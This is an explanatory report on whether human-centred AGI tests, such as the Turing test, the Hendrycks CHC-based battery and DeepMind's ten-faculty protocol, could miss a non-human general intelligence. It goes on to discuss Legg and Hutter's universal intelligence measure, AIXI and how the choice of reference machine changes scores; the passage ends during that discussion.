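# Whether human-centred benchmarks can miss non-human general intelligence

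## Two ways to test for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is capable across a broad range of tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks count, and therefore about how to tell whether such a system exists. Most tests use tasks that people do well and set the pass mark by human performance. A smaller group of researchers tries to score any agent over a very wide range of tasks, without using people as the template. The question is whether human-centred tests could miss a system that is generally capable but has little in common with a human mind.

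In an imaginary case, an engineering firm owns a program, called the controller, that learns from streams of numbers. Once engineers connect it to a chemical reactor, it works out within a day how to keep the yield high. It learns just as quickly to manage a power grid and the traffic on a data network, and to play a card game whose rules nobody has given it. But it has no language, so it cannot follow a children's story, and it cannot find the kettle in a photograph of a kitchen. It would score below a small child on a test of reading, conversation and recognising everyday objects. Whether that score is a mistake depends on what AGI means and on what failing a test can show.

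### What AGI has meant

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in almost any part of industry or war "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". The standard is human because the jobs are ones people now do, but the systems need not be humanlike. Gubrud expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to develop through "varied and unexpected forms".

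The term caught on through a different source, a book on powerful AI edited by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, date it to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. They also quote the book's definition, which does not mention people. It describes a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied, complex problems in varied settings, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

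Later definitions of general intelligence are again based on what humans do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) review these and other definitions and find no agreement. They argue that agreement is unlikely because calling something intelligent praises it as well as describing it, so every definition carries a view about which abilities are worth having.

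Whether the controller counts as AGI depends on the definition. Most paid work involves language and other people, so the controller is not AGI by OpenAI's definition, and a test that fails it is correct. It arguably qualifies under the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, if we are lenient about self-understanding. Goertzel adds that no real intelligence will be totally general, since every system is better at some kinds of problem than at others. This presumably applies to people too. A human-centred test can miss AGI only if the term has the broader sense of capability across many kinds of task, with no fixed list. The rest of this report uses that sense.

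### Benchmarks and general measures

Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so testers use stand-ins. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In its example, the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the system's short answer exactly matches the correct one. A GSM8K score measures reasoning only to the extent that the word problems and the marking are a good proxy for it, a property psychologists call construct validity.

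The link between a benchmark and the ability it is meant to measure is often weak. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a definition that other researchers dispute. A poor benchmark can give a high score to a system that lacks the ability or a low score to one that has it.

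A human-centred benchmark is one whose tasks, scoring or pass mark come from what people can do. Examples include test batteries based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human mental abilities, and Google DeepMind's list of ten cognitive faculties. A general measure is a test or formula meant to score any agent on a wide range of tasks, without using human abilities as a template. The best-known is universal intelligence, a formula for an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

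There are decent reasons to start from human cognition. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system with every human cognitive capability would be a historic milestone with countless uses, and that psychology and neuroscience have spent decades mapping human cognition. But they concede that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems, and that researchers are likely to find cognitive processes in those systems that people lack. A list of faculties based on research on people has no obvious place for such a process, however useful it is.

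Someone could go further and argue that people define intelligence, much as a metal bar in Paris once defined the metre. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes this comparison and contrasts it with the view that both insects and people think. If people are the standard, human-centred benchmarks don't miss intelligence in a system unlike them, because the system has none. This position is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the "general" in AGI, and it doesn't help anyone who needs to know what the controller might do next.

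### Two ways to be wrong

A test with a pass mark has four possible outcomes.

| | The system is generally capable | The system is not generally capable |
|---|---|---|
| It passes | Right pass | False pass |
| It fails | Miss | Right fail |

The controller's failure at reading and conversation is a miss, or false negative. The standard example of a false pass, or false positive, is a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a creature that looks human but runs on a gigantic look-up tree, with a stored response for every input it could meet at every stage of its life. It would talk exactly as a person does, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

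No one could build a lookup table large enough to pass the Turing test. The entry on *The Turing Test* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Drew McDermott's calculation that a table covering 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. The entry also notes that other kinds of fake might still work. Testers already know of a simpler kind, in which a model that saw a benchmark's answers during training scores well without having the ability being tested.

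How much a tester should infer from a pass or a failure depends on whether passing is sufficient for general intelligence, necessary for it, or both. Winning an Olympic marathon is sufficient to show that someone can run a long way, but it isn't necessary, because millions of people who can run a long way will never win one. Not having won is therefore almost no evidence that someone can't run far.

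Real tests give evidence rather than proof, but a pass can still be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test of reading and conversation passes 90% of generally capable systems with human-like minds, 5% of generally capable systems with very different minds, and 1% of systems with no general capability. A tester thinks a system of the very different kind has a 50% chance of being generally capable. A pass should raise that estimate to about 83%, while a failure should lower it only to about 49%.

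By Bayes' theorem, a failure multiplies the odds that the system is general by the chance that a general system of that sort would fail, divided by the chance that a non-general one would. Here that ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, which is almost 1, so the failure barely changes the tester's confidence that the system is general. For a system with a human-like mind, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.99, and the same failure would cut that confidence from 50% to about 9%. A failure is informative only when there was good reason to expect a general system to pass. Trying a test out on people gives that reason for people, but not for systems very unlike them.

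### The Turing test and the seagulls

The oldest human-centred test of machine intelligence shows the same pattern. In Turing's (1950) imitation game, now known as the Turing test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and must decide which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

When Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, he raised the possibility that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". A man pretending to be a machine would do badly too, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. A machine that fails may therefore still be intelligent, though passing is some evidence that it is. The test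 also penalises some strengths. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that a machine has to pretend to be bad at sums and fake a few typing errors to pass, which makes the game a test of humanness.

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates the point with a parable. On a large Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight and fail. They reject moving through the air because a thrown pebble does that, staying up because clouds and balloons do that, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both but cannot fly. They settle instead on a test in which one radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks the candidate machine. The philosophers may run any experiment they like, but they see only the screens, and the machine passes if they can never tell the two apart.

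Bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs correctly fail the test, but so do helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats, beetles and hummingbirds. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, perhaps only seagulls from that island. The philosophers are careful to say that failing the test doesn't prove that something can't fly, but they still can't use it to show that a helicopter flies.

French argues that a conversation is as hard to fake as a seagull's flight because ordinary questions draw on associations that people pick up by living a human life. Most English speakers would dislike "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, though they could not fully explain why. A judge could put dozens of such questions to a sample of people beforehand and then see which of the two hidden players answers more like the sample. French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Cycling,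 crawling and wearing long trousers would all be different for it, so its associations would differ too, and a careful judge would detect it, though nobody thinks that the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence. French also thinks the rules cannot simply ban such questions, because any question that probes analogy or categorisation draws on the same associations.

Passing a test that only human-like minds can pass can still be evidence of intelligence. French claimed that the Turing test guarantees only culturally oriented human intelligence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that anything with that kind of intelligence is intelligent. French (2000) repeats that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objects that the test is too hard and too anthropocentric to be useful for machines in general.

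French now looks wrong about how hard the test is, at least with ordinary judges. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 decisively passed a Turing test in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, though it had never fallen off a bicycle or smelled a rose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science maintains that no reported run has met Turing's own conditions. That is hard to settle, since by its own account Turing fixed neither the length of the game nor the number of rounds, and people still argue about the scoring. French's judge, who would have survey data, would also be harder to fool than most. Still, a machine can evidently pick up a great many human associations from human writing, without living a human life.

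That exempts language models from French's argument, but the argument still applies unchanged to the controller. GPT-4.5 passed because its training had made it resemble people in the ways that a conversation tests. The controller learned from reactor readings, so it has no such resemblance.

Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence than French allowed. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* notes that judges have mistaken clearly unintelligent programs for people and, at least once, a person for a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) holds that the test offers at best probabilistic support for intelligence. Passing many long games against skilled judges is strong evidence, unlike passing one short game against a casual judge.

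### Why a miss matters

People act on these verdicts. Scientific American reported that in October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when that happened, so failing to recognise AGI would cost somebody money.

The more serious danger is that people mistake a capable system for a harmless one. Among people, failure at an easy task is a fair sign of wider problems. An adult who cannot find the kettle in a kitchen, for example, is probably unfit to run a power grid. It is natural to judge the controller the same way, but the inference does not hold for it. A company or regulator that ranked systems by their scores on human tasks would put the controller near the bottom, and might then give it wide access and little supervision. Gubrud's paper on arms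 races suggests why that would be a mistake. He cared whether a system could take over work such as running a factory or planning a battle, and saw no need for it to have any competence that the work did not require.

Testers could check for dangerous abilities one by one instead of testing for generality. This is sensible, but it covers only the abilities that someone thought to check, and a system whose main talent is learning new tasks is the most likely to have others. Lowering the pass mark would not solve the problem either. If the mark on a reading test were low enough for the controller to pass, almost any system would pass, including many that are not general at all.

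## Test batteries built on human abilities

The Turing test gives a single result for a mixture of abilities, so a failure doesn't show which ability was missing. A battery is a set of tests, each for a different ability, whose scores testers report together. A system like the controller could fail at conversation and still earn points for reasoning or memory. How much this helps it depends on which abilities the battery covers and how testers combine the scores. Two recent batteries for AI systems, one from a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the other from Google DeepMind, start from a classification of human abilities.

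### Where the map comes from

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory summarises more than a century of test results. Psychologists gave people many different mental tests and measured how strongly scores on each pair of tests were correlated. They then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find a smaller set of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually also good at repeating nonsense words, but only slightly better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, the two repetition tasks probably draw on a shared ability that rotating shapes uses much less.

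The resulting map has three levels. The lowest contains narrow abilities such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. These group into broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and processing speed. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who co-wrote the Hendrycks paper, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

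Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people's scores. An ability that no person has produces no such differences, so the method cannot find it, however useful it might be. For example, nobody can watch ten thousand pressure gauges at once and learn how they affect one another. If a machine can, a century of testing people would not have revealed a factor for that ability. It is also unclear whether machines' abilities group together as people's do. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns against inferring the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) divisions from correlations among language models' scores.

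### Ten domains, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To test for this, they adapted CHC theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of a total score, with 100% signifying AGI. They split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which CHC theory has often treated as one broad ability. They left out physical abilities such as touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators.

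The battery is a list of task descriptions with examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions, but it also lets two graders reach different totals. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) |
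|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
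| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's profile is jagged, with very high scores on some abilities and very low ones on others. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, which draw on the huge amount of text in its training data. It earned no points for storing new memories, whether of facts, stories or exact sequences. All four of its points for retrieval were for fluency, and it got none for avoiding made-up facts. Its three points for speed were for reading, writing and arithmetic, and it got none for the other speed tests, such as reaction time and moving a pointer.

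The controller would score close to zero, since nearly every task involves language, pictures or sound. Its greatest strength is closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues call adaptation, which is working out an unstated sorting rule only from feedback on each attempt. Even if a tester found a way to present that task as numbers, it would add just 1% to the controller's score.

The battery also gives no credit for doing something much better than people do. Its mathematics tests go up to calculus, and GPT-5 already earned all ten points. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Yet GPT-6 Astra could not earn more points than GPT-5 for mathematics in the Hendrycks battery. This cap is reasonable for judging whether a system has reached the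 level of an educated adult, but it means that exceptional ability in one domain cannot make up for a gap in another.

There appear to be no published scores for newer models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Jolakoski and colleagues needed a frontier model's scores for a paper dated September 2026, they used GPT-5's. The 57% is therefore the score of a model more than a year old, in a field that changes quickly.

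The lack of newer scores matters because people have started to announce that AGI is here. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a similar claim against several families of AGI definition. The claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, held under definitions based on task performance but not under the psychometric definition, which also counts the tasks that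 a system cannot do.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues thought that earlier proposals, including the Hendrycks battery, didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. Their list of ten faculties draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models as well as test scores. Eight of the faculties are basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

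Their protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

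Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, chosen to represent the population. This step is expensive. The participants must have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system.

Finally, testers calculate the percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a cognitive profile. The paper contains only made-up profiles because the required tests did not yet exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them.

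The DeepMind list suits an unfamiliar kind of mind better than the Hendrycks battery does, because it covers what a system can do regardless of how it does it. For example, Burnell and colleagues note that "short-term" and "long-term" memory are mechanisms of the human brain that may not be relevant to an AI system, so they ask only how well the system keeps track of information over time. They also say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

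Burnell and colleagues' list of abilities includes one that people lack. A language model takes in text directly, as a stream of symbols, whereas a person has to see it, hear it or feel it in braille. They count this as a kind of perception but set the standard by human reading, so an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They acknowledge that AI systems already have other non-human abilities, such as sensing distance with laser pulses (LiDAR) and generating images directly, and they expect more to appear. They leave these for future versions of the list, which they say will need ways to identify and include them.

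Until then, such abilities add nothing to a system's score by themselves. Adding them would also be awkward, because a profile places a system among human scores. If no person can do a task, a system that can barely do it and one that does it superbly would both beat 100% of the people in the sample.

### Ten scores and one verdict

The same ten scores can lead to very different verdicts, depending on how testers combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues take the average, which allows strengths to make up for weaknesses. They warn that a system could total 90% while scoring zero for memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit it. So they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

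With a pass mark of 100%, however, averaging makes no difference to who passes, because each domain is capped at ten points and a system needs full marks in all of them. Keeping a musical beat and judging simple patterns in music are each worth one point. A deaf professor would therefore fail, and so would a system that could do everything except keep a beat, with a score of 99%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every domain the same weight. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. He suggests weighting each domain by both how strongly it correlates with *g* in people and how much other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

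These weights seem to conflict with his argument, because storage gets only 7%, less than under equal weighting, while GPT-5's best domains get more: 13% for mathematics and 12% for reading and writing. Applying his weights to the published scores would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. The weights also tie the total more closely to human minds, since an ability counts for more if it correlates with general intelligence in people. Reynolds calls them a starting point, to be revised once researchers have measured how a weakness in one ability affects the others in AI systems.

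A stricter way to combine the scores comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain, because human abilities depend on one another and a complex system can do only as much as its weakest part allows. His measure uses the generalised mean:

AGI<sub>p</sub> = [ (s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n ]<sup>1/p</sup>

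Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the domain scores, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down harder. At 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean, which for ten domains means multiplying the scores together and taking the tenth root, so that a single zero wipes out everything else. As p heads towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Instead of choosing one value, Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1:

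AGI<sub>AUC</sub> = ½ ∫ AGI<sub>p</sub> dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, not 57%.) To keep the formula from collapsing, he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. Without this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would fall from 16% to 0%, but its final score would fall only from 24% to about 22%.

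The table compares the two models with two imaginary systems: a specialist with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth, and a mediocre system with half marks in all ten.

| System | Average | Coherence-based measure | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 24% | 0% |
| Full marks in nine domains, zero in one | 90% | about 38% | 0% |
| Half marks in all ten domains | 50% | 50% | 50% |

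The specialist ranks far above the mediocre system on the average but below it on the coherence-based measure. Which ranking is better depends on what the specialist cannot do. If it cannot store memories, it will fail at almost any long project, and Fourati's penalty seems fair. If it cannot process sound, it could still run a power grid or prove theorems. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest component limits its power. But a missing component limits an engine only if the engine needs it, and the coherence-based measure treats all ten domains as essential to every job.

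Fourati offers some support for the lower figures from other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual puzzles. Those scores are closer to GPT-5's lower figure of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's lower figure of 7% is close to the roughly 6% it scored on another hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved is a different quantity from a percentage of human proficiency, and an easier or harder set of puzzles would have given a different match.

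A bigger problem is that a strict measure depends heavily on how abilities are divided into domains. GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues separated from retrieval. If they had kept long-term memory as one domain and averaged its two parts, GPT-5 would have scored 20% there. Its overall average would have risen from 57% to 61%, but its coherence-based score would have risen from 24% to about 54%. Jolakoski and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they grouped the ten domains into two. Of all their choices about where to put each domain, their treatment of the two memory domains changed GPT-5's result most.

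The strictest approach is to require a pass in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not set a pass mark, but they say a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. One of their example profiles is of a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties.

Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten faculties were uncorrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would pass. A system that passed would therefore have shown impressive breadth, but one that failed might have fallen short in the same way most people do.

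### Whether outside tools should count

GPT-5's zero for storage also depends on what testers count as part of GPT-5. They switch off external tools for the long-term memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues regard many uses of such tools as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a serious weakness. For example, search lets a model look up facts it cannot reliably recall, which makes its answers more accurate but leaves its own recall as poor as before. Another example is the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. Users paste in whole codebases or long records of earlier work, so the model appears to remember them.

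Hendrycks and colleagues distrust these workarounds for practical reasons. Very long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Search retrieves facts from a database, but it cannot replace a memory that grows with private experience. Reynolds has a similar worry about a system that reasons well today and badly on similar problems tomorrow, once its context has gone. A single test session would not reveal this problem, so he proposes teaching a system something and testing it again after a delay, without outside support. On this view, a system tested with its tools on could pass without having the ability being tested.

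Burnell and colleagues mostly take the opposite view. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone would also be a poor guide to what the system does in use.

They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend partly on its harness, the software that passes it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. They compare this to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what the system remembers. They leave the decision about tools to each test's designers, but insist that human participants get the same tools as the AI.

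The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society.

Barring external tools could distort test results more for a mind built from several parts. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a single member of one alien species is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five together exchange thoughts by high-pitched sound and form one person who can converse with humans. An examiner who tested the animals one at a time would wrongly conclude that the planet had no people. An AI system could have a similar structure, with one program that reasons, another that stores and organises what the system has learned,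 and a third that searches the store. If testers class the memory programs as external tools and switch them off, the system will fail memory tests even if it remembers well with all its parts running.

The battery's stated purpose answers much of this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to define human-level AI, and they say they want to know whether a system has the narrow abilities that people have. They prefer tests that isolate each ability over general tasks that a system might solve by compensating for a weakness. A system that fails when it cannot compensate is not AGI by their definition, so saying that the battery missed it would apply a broader definition than theirs.

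But the definition Hendrycks and colleagues give also includes matching an adult's versatility and proficiency, which a mind made of several parts could do. Having separate parts cannot disqualify it. The human brain has modules too, as Burnell and colleagues note, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that an AI's long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's internal settings. They would presumably give that module credit for remembering yesterday's conversation, but give none to a database that remembered it equally well.

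"A Definition of AGI" does not rule out every kind of compensation. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that can reason at length before answering, which arguably uses its skill with language to make up for weaker logic. It is reasonable to distinguish a workaround that is clumsy and expensive to run from a memory that works, but the two differ in performance, which testers could measure by giving the complete system a month of work and checking what it remembers at the end. A zero for memory with the memory programs switched off shows only that the remaining parts cannot store memories on their own.

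## Measures meant for any agent

Both batteries test abilities drawn from research on people, which is why the controller would do so badly on them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to measure intelligence without a list of human abilities. They wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body, and they thought separate tests for each kind of system could not provide it. They surveyed expert definitions of intelligence and summarised them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

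### Building the formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after several rounds and switch to guessing zero or two.

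The reward takes the place of instructions. A dog cannot understand an explanation of a trick, so trainers use treats. Legg and Hutter likewise did not want to assume that a machine understands language. Rewards also suit the controller, which already learns from streams of numbers. The drawback is that an agent may score low either because it could not do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

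Legg and Hutter score an agent in one environment by its total reward, averaged over chance events such as coin tosses. They had to decide how much patience should count. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to get 0.9 a round, while another gets only 0.2 a round for 80 rounds of exploring and then 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but the explorer overtakes it after round 640. Legg and Hutter leave this decision to each environment, which can give no more than 1 in total reward. How the environment spreads that reward over time determines how much patience counts.

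Legg and Hutter then include every computable environment, meaning any whose behaviour (or probabilities, if it involves chance) a computer program could generate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

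Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen model computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random digits has high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

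The complete formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments that respect the limit on total reward. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the reward that π can expect in μ. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. We multiply reward by weight in every environment and add up the results (Σ) to get Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

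IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add only about 10<sup>−301</sup> to its score. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude learner would beat it just by recording which action has brought the most reward after each observation, which helps a little in a huge number of environments. Because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, they were unsure whether people would score far above some learning algorithms.

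AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, initially gives each the weight 2<sup>−K</sup>, and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the environments that remain.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate a universal intelligence score. The score is a sum of infinitely many terms, but the more serious obstacle is that K, the length of the shortest program that generates an environment, cannot be computed in general. A tester can find a short program, but proving that it is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify which ones (the halting problem).

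Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians still test for many of them, and they know from the definition what to look for.

### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, and so does every score. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. Agent P is very good at A and poor at B and C, while agent Q is the reverse.

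| Environment | P's expected reward | Q's expected reward | K on the first machine (weight) | K on the second machine (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 (0.5) | 3 (0.125) |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 (0.125) | 2 (0.25) |
| **P's score** | | | **0.525** | **0.2625** |
| **Q's score** | | | **0.4875** | **0.7125** |

On the first machine, P scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.525 and narrowly beats Q, even though Q does well in two of the three environments. On the second machine, Q wins easily, although neither agent has changed.

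Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with the right translation program, so switching computers adds at most the length of that program to K. The addition matters little when K is in the millions. But each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so a translation program of only 10 bits can change that weight by a factor of 1,024.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes how the choice of reference machine affects the weight each environment receives. If the machine resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments that are easy to describe with lists have shorter programs and count for more. If it resembles Prolog, a language built around logical rules, environments with a rule-like structure count for more. By the same reasoning, a machine with English grammar and a dictionary built in would give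 more weight to conversation, and the controller's score would fall. A tester could bring back the human template this way without listing any human abilities.

### How to make AIXI fail

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect can be large when the choice of machine is unrestricted. They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to the possibilities before it has any evidence.

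Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", and define a trap based on it. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments. If the agent ever deviates, the reward drops to zero and stays there for ever, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a reference machine on which the trap has a very short program, so AIXI initially assigns the trap a much higher probability than the ordinary mixture.

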